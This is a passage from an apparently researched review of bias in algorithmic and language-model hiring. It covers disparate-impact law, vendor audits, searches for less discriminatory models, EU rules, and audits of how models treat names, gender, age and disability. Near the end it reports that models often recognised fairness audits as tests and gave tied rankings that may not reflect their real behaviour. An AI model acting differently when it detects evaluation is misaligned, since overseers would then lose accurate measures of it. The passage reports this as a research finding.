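| Re-ranking | For each list | A target share for each group | Some lower scores rank above higher ones |

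American employers once had a form of separate cut-offs through the General Aptitude Test Battery, which Raghavan and colleagues describe. The US Employment Service developed the test in the 1940s. Because average scores differed between ethnic groups, the service reported each person's result as a percentile within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and other). Taking the top 10% of each group then gives equal selection rates and still ranks people within each group by score. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended continuing it because minority applicants would otherwise suffer more false rejections, but Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

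### What vendors did instead

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues examined how companies that sold hiring assessments dealt with bias. They selected 18 of 322 recruitment companies, keeping those that had English-language websites, screened applicants with predictive technology, and disclosed enough to study. They read everything on the companies' sites, including reports and recorded webinars. They didn't ask for demonstrations, so the review covers what vendors said in public and can't show how any product performed.

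Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments. One of them, PredictiveHire, argued that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Every vendor that made a concrete claim was referring to equal selection rates. HireVue, which analyzed video interviews, and pymetrics, which had applicants play computer games, gave the most detail. They built a model, tested it for adverse impact, removed or gave less weight to features closely correlated with the protected trait, and tested again. Both said that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

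Raghavan and colleagues group this method with training under a constraint, because the developer uses group membership while building the model but the finished model does not. They say it should do worse than ranking applicants by percentile within each group, because a feature that reveals sex may also help distinguish good applicants from bad ones, and deleting it can make the ranking within each group less accurate.

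Under the federal Guidelines, an employer must validate a test only if it has a disparate impact. A vendor that removes the disparity to meet the four-fifths rule therefore also removes its clients' legal obligation to show that the test predicts anything. Even a test that selected applicants at random would pass the rule. Most vendors' websites did not make clear whether the vendors had validated their models. Vendors also had little reason to check for differential validity, where a test ranks members of one group more accurately than those of another. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) argues that using comparisons of selection rates as a target raises new concerns, including that developers can game them, and recommends combining several measures.

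### The audit of pymetrics

The following year pymetrics let outsiders check its claims, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company worked. Between 50 and 100 of a client's best employees played twelve games, and the company trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players. It then tested the model on a separate set of more than 10,000 players who had stated their sex and ethnicity. The company said it released a model only if every group's pass rate was at least four fifths of the highest group's.

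The auditors examined the program itself, six recent projects for clients, and one more project together with its data. They had five questions:

1. Did the program calculate the four-fifths test correctly? It did, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories.
2. Did the models use sex or ethnicity directly? They did not.
3. Could a client get a biased model through by supplying distorted data, such as 50 records from a single employee? The auditors tried and failed. The program either corrected the bias or refused to go on.
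4. Could a careless or dishonest employee of pymetrics release a biased model? Nothing in the software prevented it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
5. Did the preparation of the data hide any bias? When players skipped part of a game, the company filled in a typical value, and some groups had more missing values than others. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed.

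The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how the models performed after release. They could not establish whether the players in the company's test set resembled the people who would apply. The audit is therefore good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it advertised, but it provides very little evidence about whether the company's models chose the right people.

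The company paid for the work through a grant to the auditors' university before it heard the results. Four of the paper's eight authors were company employees. The contract let the auditors publish unfavorable findings, and they state that the company did not alter the methods or results.

Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and sex. They were left out because regulators did not require them and the parties feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet the company's own standard could expose it to a lawsuit.

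### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later used results for real applicants, which the audit lacked. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company had no power to veto their findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 cutoff for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance, after adjusting for the number of positions tested. About 11% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5% against Asian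 applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Equal treatment in those positions would have meant about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants.

This doesn't contradict the audit, because a model can pass on a reference group of volunteers and fail on applicants for a particular job. The auditors had pointed out this gap in the evidence. But the finding is a serious problem for a vendor that promises to correct bias before release. The true number of affected positions may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so the disparities aren't proof of illegal discrimination.

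The same records help test the concern that applicants rejected by one employer will also be rejected by others using the same vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues on 108 large companies, such repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics assess 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

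### Equally accurate models and the less discriminatory alternative

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics might have found models that served its clients as well with smaller gaps between groups. There is reason to think such models often exist, because two models can each get 85 decisions in 100 right but make their mistakes about different people. One model's errors may be mostly rejections of qualified women, while the other's fall evenly on both sexes. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It can arise from differences as trivial as the random numbers a program uses in training.

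This matters in court because a plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one used to be hard, but software can now produce a hundred candidate models in an afternoon. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that once bias can be corrected cheaply and with almost no loss of accuracy, an employer may be liable for not trying. Some legal scholars and computer scientists go further and want firms to have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model.

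Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out how far such a duty could reach. They start with a defense that firms might raise, that accuracy makes a gap between groups unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as

U = TPR − c × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and c is how much the firm minds passing unqualified people. If A is the group with the higher base rate, a selection with no gap at all can match the firm's model whenever that model's usefulness is no higher than

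U* = 1 − min(n(A)/n₊, c × n(B)/n₋) × (p(A) − p(B))

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of applicants in each group, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants overall, and p is a group's base rate. For the 200 applicants in the example, with c at 1, the threshold is 1 − (100/130) × 0.3, or about 0.77. A tool that passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones scores 0.6, which is below the threshold. A tool that passes all 70 qualified applicants, plus 30 unqualified applicants from group B, would select 50 people from each group and score about 0.77.

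Nobody could make that selection without already knowing who was qualified. Laufer and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model can close the gap. Few hiring tools are accurate enough to reach the threshold, so the theorem shows only that closing the gap is mathematically possible.

If the law requires only a significant improvement, a firm also can't validly object that searching for a less discriminatory model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, but a firm with full information about its applicants could quickly get very close.

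A more awkward problem is how a court would recognize a better model. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that selects everyone in the firm's old records who turned out well, and everyone in the recent pool of applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap in selection rates between groups in the recent pool, but it is useless for choosing among applicants. Developers normally catch such rules by testing them on new data, but in a lawsuit both sides have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how well a proposed model can reasonably be expected to perform in future, partly by whether it is much more complicated than the firm's own. They also warn against judging a firm by information that became available only after it started using its model.

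Researchers tried a simple search for a less biased model, using income and credit records instead of hiring data. They trained 100 versions of a model on random samples of the same records, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups, and tested it on new data. On the income data, the gap between men and women fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, 1.7 for another and one point for a third. The third type also became slightly more useful to the firm, while the second became slightly less so. On the much smaller credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement. A search of this kind is easy to run and sometimes doesn't reduce accuracy, but the improvements are modest.

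The chosen model often didn't have the smallest gap on new data. With the third type, it had the smallest gap of the hundred models only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory than the one it chose, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing firms for that.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether a better model exists, designed for data in which outcomes are known only for some people. The test assumes that no better model exists unless there is enough evidence in the data that one does. An employer with few records would therefore usually pass, whether or not it had looked for a better model.

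### Two prohibitions that pull against each other

Title VII forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and correcting for one can violate the ban on the other. The 1991 amendment bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests or otherwise altering the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it rules out separate cut-offs on those grounds for most purposes. Re-ranking applicants by sex is at least as risky, though re-ranking a list of people who haven't applied, such as LinkedIn's, is further from what Congress had in mind.

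The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had tested its firefighters for promotion. White candidates for lieutenant passed at nearly twice the rate of Black candidates, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued and won. The Court held that an employer may throw out results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates were not enough, because the city might have been able to defend the test as job-related.

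The Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Defenders of group-aware training rely on this distinction. The developer uses race or sex while building the model, before any applicant has earned a result that the employer could take away. The finished model applies one formula to everyone, so two applicants with the same record get the same score.

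Critics can answer that the developer still picks a model because of the racial makeup of the people it selects. Some applicants would have passed under the version she discarded, even if nobody can name them. The objection is strongest when she gives up accuracy to narrow the gap. It is weaker when she chooses between two equally accurate models, because no applicant has a better claim to one than to the other. Replacing a model for future applicants is also easier to defend than rescoring people who have already applied, which resembles what New Haven did. When Raghavan and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no court case that had tested algorithmic correction.

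*Ricci* also left open whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In a separate opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Justice Scalia warned that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" could not be put off forever. The blog considers the current Supreme Court ready to settle the question.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

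In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce rules against practices with unintended discriminatory effects, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory reports that the EEOC's current enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact.

The June 2026 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, which called the federal Guidelines unconstitutional, would also make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce a less harmful, equally effective alternative.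 An employer that never searched for a better model would then face little legal risk for that failure.

Former leaders of the EEOC have published a reply, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two prohibitions as compatible, that the majority in *Ricci* had reconciled them, and that the Justice Department relies on an opinion by Scalia that no other justice joined. Another firm, Epstein Becker Green, stresses that the department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law.

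The EEOC has also withdrawn a protection for employers that try to correct disparities. Its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action described when an employer could voluntarily take race or sex into account, for instance after finding that a practice had an actual or potential adverse impact. The commission voted on June 29, 2026 to rescind them, and the rescission took effect on July 6, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense. A separate plan to rescind the Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC's rescission of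 those Guidelines would not affect how other federal agencies apply them.

An American employer therefore faces legal risk whether it corrects a disparity or leaves it alone. The EEOC is now more likely to object to a correction that takes account of race than to an uncorrected disparity, but state agencies and private plaintiffs, such as those suing the software company Workday, can still object to the disparity. The safest corrections don't depend on group membership, such as choosing a better label, adding a missing qualification to the data, or using a rubric of job-related criteria. An employer can justify these as ways to find better workers. Measuring whether they narrowed the gap still requires data on race and sex, but measuring a gap is much easier to defend than adjusting scores to close it.

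### The European approach

In the European Union, getting the data is often the harder part. EU data-protection law generally forbids companies to process information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. A developer who obeys it may have no means of finding out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. (Sex and age are not on the list, so checking for those gaps is easier.)

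The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of such software to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will be used on.

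The same article lets providers process the sensitive information when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the information from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission to use the data does not authorize a lower cut-off for one ethnic group, which European equality law still governs.

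The Act's original timetable applied these duties to hiring tools from August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so they may not apply from the August date. The Act also has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A provider has to look for bias and reduce it, but must decide for itself which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable.

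## What language models do with an applicant's identity

The first premise of the argument for correction is that developers can find where a bias comes from. This is hardest to do for general language models, because they never learned from an employer's records and most developers don't publish the text they train on. Researchers therefore test finished models with matched résumés, much as economists once tested employers, and study how a few unusually open models changed during training.

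### Associations from general text

A language model first learns to predict the next word of its training text. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model that picks up the pattern will predict better. One measure of how strongly a text links two words is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

P(a) and P(b) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. If two words each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.04%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is positive.

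Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked how models learn stereotypes, using more than 780 versions of various models saved during training. They gave each version pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another as full of diligent people, and recorded which sentence it rated as more probable. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of initial training and changed little afterwards. The preference was stronger where the training text linked the stereotyped words more closely. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs stereotypes along with the other word patterns that make it fluent, but their evidence for this is a correlation.

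Even a developer who accepts that explanation may not know which training text to delete. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Chance also affected the scores. Ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored as much as 19 percentage points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance, though only four points apart overall.

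After this initial stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward answers that people prefer. This training could weaken an association if the examples discourage judging people by race or sex, or reverse it if answers supporting women and minorities are so common that the model learns to rate those groups higher. Both are hypotheses, and an audit of finished models alone can't test them.

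### A reversal between model generations

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the finance researchers Gao, Jiang and Yan tested fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs of résumés, only the one with the white-sounding name got a yes, and in 443, only the one with the Black-sounding name did. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all the pairs. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored white-sounding names. Seven clearly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favored them by about 0.4 points, which could be luck given the number of models tested, and four had no detectable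 gap.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with results, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no detectable gap. OpenAI's models favored white-sounding names in 2023, but GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black-sounding names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender.

The models' rates of yes answers differed greatly, so a gap in percentage points can mislead. The impact ratio allows a fairer comparison, whichever group has the lower rate. The models' rates below are approximate, calculated from each model's overall rate and its gap.

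| Who decided | Group behind | Callback rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 large US employers | Black applicants | 23.0% and 25.1% | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Black applicants | 90% and 92% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White applicants | 40.5% and 43.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Men | 22% and 28% | 0.79 |

By this measure, the model that supposedly reproduced human discrimination had a much smaller disparity than the employers did, although it rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than white applicants. Llama-3.1-8B disadvantaged white applicants nearly as much as the employers disadvantaged Black applicants. Claude 3 Haiku's treatment of men falls just below the four-fifths threshold. Title VII protects men and white applicants too. Because the résumés matched, differences in qualifications can't explain any of these gaps.

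The reversal depends on a single model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The prompt was also unlike careful screening. It gave the employer, job title, location and date but no job requirements, and it allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Models that can reason before answering ran at their lowest reasoning setting. An employer that asks for a score with reasons might get different results.

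Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that successive rounds of later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back. They didn't test this, and changes in the training text or model size could also explain the pattern.

### Comparing models before and after later training

A better test compares the same model before and after further training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They created candidates for 177 occupations and had each model make 70,800 choices between two candidates. Each résumé explicitly stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

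Across 20 finished models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for comparable men, 8% higher for Black than for white candidates, and 6% lower for disabled than for non-disabled candidates. Between two otherwise identical candidates, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one about 48 times in 100.

In the ten matched pairs, later training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. These effects started out tiny because the versions without that training chose almost at random. The weight the models gave to qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier size. Relative to qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates therefore grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

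*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten other pairs of models but indicated race and gender through names. On average, later training shifted decisions slightly towards Black applicants, but almost all of the shift came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. They had favored white-sounding names by 7.1 and 6.5 points before later training and had hardly any gap afterwards. Later training can therefore remove a racial bias, but the other eight models showed no consistent shift.

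These results don't necessarily conflict with what Yahia and colleagues found, that stereotypes mostly survive later training. They measured the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and those can remain stereotyped while the model's choices between applicants change.

Comparing saved versions can therefore tell a developer at which stage a gap appeared. Finding the training examples that caused it is harder. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its data. Conversations that supported equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those that supported gender equality and 40% rarer than those that supported racial equality. This could explain why disabled candidates did worst. To test this, someone would have to add the missing examples and retrain the model. An employer that rents a closed model can't even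 compare saved versions, because it has access only to the finished one.

### Age and disability

Later training affected age bias more consistently than racial bias. Bone and colleagues changed graduation dates so that applicants appeared to be either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old. Later training lowered the older group's callback rate relative to the younger group's by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. All ten finished models favored younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. The Olmo models' age bias grew while they were learning from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their skills and experience, so a developer can't fix the age bias by skipping it.

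The models also agreed with one another more after later training. In 17.3% of cases, at least nine of the ten usually passed over the same applicant, up from 5.6%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of this increase to agreement about qualifications. But the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Qualifications can't explain that difference because the profiles matched.

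Asking models for their opinions gives a very different impression. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models judge statements about whether organizations benefit more from hiring older or younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. It tested a different set of models, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, an employer shouldn't treat a model's stated views on age as evidence of how it will rank résumés.

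Models vary more in how they treat disability. The 6% penalty that Wang and colleagues found is an average, and some models favored disabled candidates. In earlier experiments they cite, humans penalized disabled applicants much more, giving them 41% fewer positive responses.

Applicants can't necessarily avoid the penalty by declining to say whether they have a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that models favored candidates who said they had no disability over both those who disclosed one and those who declined to answer. An employer that collects this information for its diversity records can avoid the problem by not passing it to the model.

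Most of this research reflects Western assumptions about disability. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined 2,820 hiring scenarios generated by six models, with candidates who varied in disability, gender, nationality and caste. Harmful portrayals, such as treating a candidate as a token, increased sharply when a disabled candidate also belonged to a disadvantaged gender or caste. The study examined only how models write about candidates, so it doesn't establish how many they would reject.

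### Salary estimates

Models that favor women when choosing whom to interview may still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Past jobs and qualifications stayed the same, while names, pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", affiliations and a few descriptive phrases changed. For instance, a woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and a man as "technical" and a "technical lead".

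Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race were much less consistent.

Part of the gap came from the descriptive phrases, so Keita and colleagues ran a second experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models. They combined men's names and pronouns with women's phrases, and women's names and pronouns with men's phrases. This splits the gap into two parts:

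total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of phrases

For DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was 2.50% (1.47% + 1.03%), and the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59% of it. Their share was 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral in the same role, and 54% for Llama as a senior expert. They had no detectable effect in the other four combinations of model and role. Phrases typical of men raised the estimate in all eight combinations.

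The headline figures therefore overstate the effect of gender alone on a model's estimate, since someone who has been a technical lead may reasonably expect higher pay than someone described as understanding. But people who write letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful, so these phrases could still put women at a real disadvantage in the model's estimate.

Keita and colleagues also asked for lists of suitable jobs, and the lists for men and women had few titles in common. Much of that difference may be ordinary randomness rather than steering by gender. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to the same prompt overlapped no more than the lists for a man and a woman did.

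An older study, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), found both patterns in the same résumés. In separate questions, it asked models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire her and how much to pay her. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet most of the models offered women less pay, with exceptions such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The average gap across industries was under three cents on the dollar. An employer that checked only which candidates reached an interview would have missed the pay gap.

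### The wording of the job advertisement

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) changes the job advertisement, whereas most audits change only the résumé. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's gender or race.

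In one experiment, half the advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive jobs, 0.13 points below men's 6.85, and 7.53 for the cooperative jobs, 0.42 points above men's 7.11. The advertisements were for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator, but the pattern remained when the researchers hid the job titles and disappeared when they showed only the titles.

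For race, each job had two advertisements with the same title. One included phrases welcoming underrepresented candidates, and the other asked for qualities like "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the exclusionary wording as a penalty on non-white candidates, whose scores fell further than those of white candidates. But white candidates scored lowest under both kinds of wording, trailing by 1.1 to 1.3 points with the inclusive advertisements and by 0.1 to 0.5 with the exclusionary ones. The inclusive advertisements therefore produced the larger disparity, which the researchers call overcorrection. The models may have treated a welcome to underrepresented candidates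 as an instruction to prefer them, though the experiment didn't test this.

The results come from models small enough to run on consumer hardware, and recommending jobs to people is a different task from screening applicants. Still, an employer using a rented model can rewrite its own advertisement, one of the few possible sources of bias it directly controls.

### Why audits disagree

Earlier audits mostly reported bias in the familiar direction. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied models that turn résumés and job descriptions into embeddings and match them. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's summary, these models favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. Keita and colleagues add that the models favored women's names in only 11% of cases. These figures measure how often a group was favored, which may differ greatly from how much it gained. Embedding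 models also work differently from chatbots, so the study isn't a baseline for measuring later chatbots' progress.

An and colleagues (2025) obtained scores for about 361,000 résumés. According to Keita and colleagues, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that Black women were among those favored. A comparison of all Black applicants with all white applicants could therefore have shown little or no difference, because the higher scores for Black women partly offset the lower scores for Black men.

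Even audits of the same model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of one version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women alike when it gave one-word answers, but in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), it clearly favored women when it scored candidates in a Japanese setting. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first of these two papers found a small but significant preference for women, and the second found no significant preference.

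The way an audit signals identity may also matter. A name suggests social class as well as race, and some models may not connect it with any group. A résumé that states the applicant's race removes this ambiguity, but real résumés in the United States rarely state it.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain the disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran tried ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five fairly recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

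The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any found for race or gender.

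This is good evidence that names have little effect on these models' answers to simple requests. It is less informative about real hiring, since the study used only twelve base résumés and switched off reasoning wherever possible. The study also didn't test age or disability.

The models also often recognized the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to explain in their own words what an undisguised ranking was for, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked identical résumés with different names as equal in every case, but they did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Those ties are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with a real pile of applications. When the rankings mixed stronger and weaker candidates, only 2% of answers mentioned fairness or bias. But mixing candidates also made small effects harder to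 measure, and the researchers needed 750 mixed rankings to rule out a hiring penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

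## Steering a language model away from identity

An employer that screens applicants with a general language model has no hiring label to replace and no past decisions to reweigh. It can tell the model to ignore race and sex, which takes almost no effort. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also alter the numbers the model computes while reading a résumé. The claim that software is easier to correct than people applies most directly to this second method, because nobody can make a similar adjustment to how a recruiter's brain responds to a name.

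### Telling the model not to discriminate

Instructions worked well in early tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to offer a job, approve a loan or grant a visa, each with a paragraph about the person concerned. Varying the person's age, race and gender gave 9,450 questions. Without added instructions, the model favored women and non-white people and disfavored people over 60.

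The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question. One stated that the law forbids considering protected traits. Another explained that the personal details appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if it had never seen them. These two cut the average bias to roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a yes. The answers also had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model was not removing discrimination by giving everyone the same answer. Tamkin and colleagues warned that they had tested only short descriptions and that results might differ for longer documents such as résumés.

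Later studies were less encouraging. Gerszberg and colleagues, who found that older models offered women more jobs but lower pay, also tried two changes to the prompt. One asked the model for its reasons, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced gender bias. Under one of these prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used anonymized résumés from Singapore, found that asking for brief reasons slightly increased the average disparity between groups.

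Instructions can fail much more badly than this. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models an applicant's name, experience, degree and number of referrals, and asked whether to make an offer. Their bias score is 0 if the model always makes the same decision whichever of four racial or ethnic groups the name suggests, and reaches 50 if it always accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two. The results for Gemma 2B, a Google model, were as follows:

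| Added instruction | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | 44% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | 28% |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 0 | 0% |

The last instruction made the model reject everyone, which produced perfectly equal treatment. Llama 3.2 3B, the other model, accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions. An auditor who looked only at the bias score would have approved both models.

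These models are far smaller than the ones most employers would rent, so the experiment is weak evidence about commercial products. But larger models also have problems with instructions when the prompt resembles a real employer's.

### What a realistic prompt does

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another came from Tamkin and colleagues, and a third was to check for hidden assumptions. The longest was several paragraphs and included a warning that a language model might favor one group out of good intentions.

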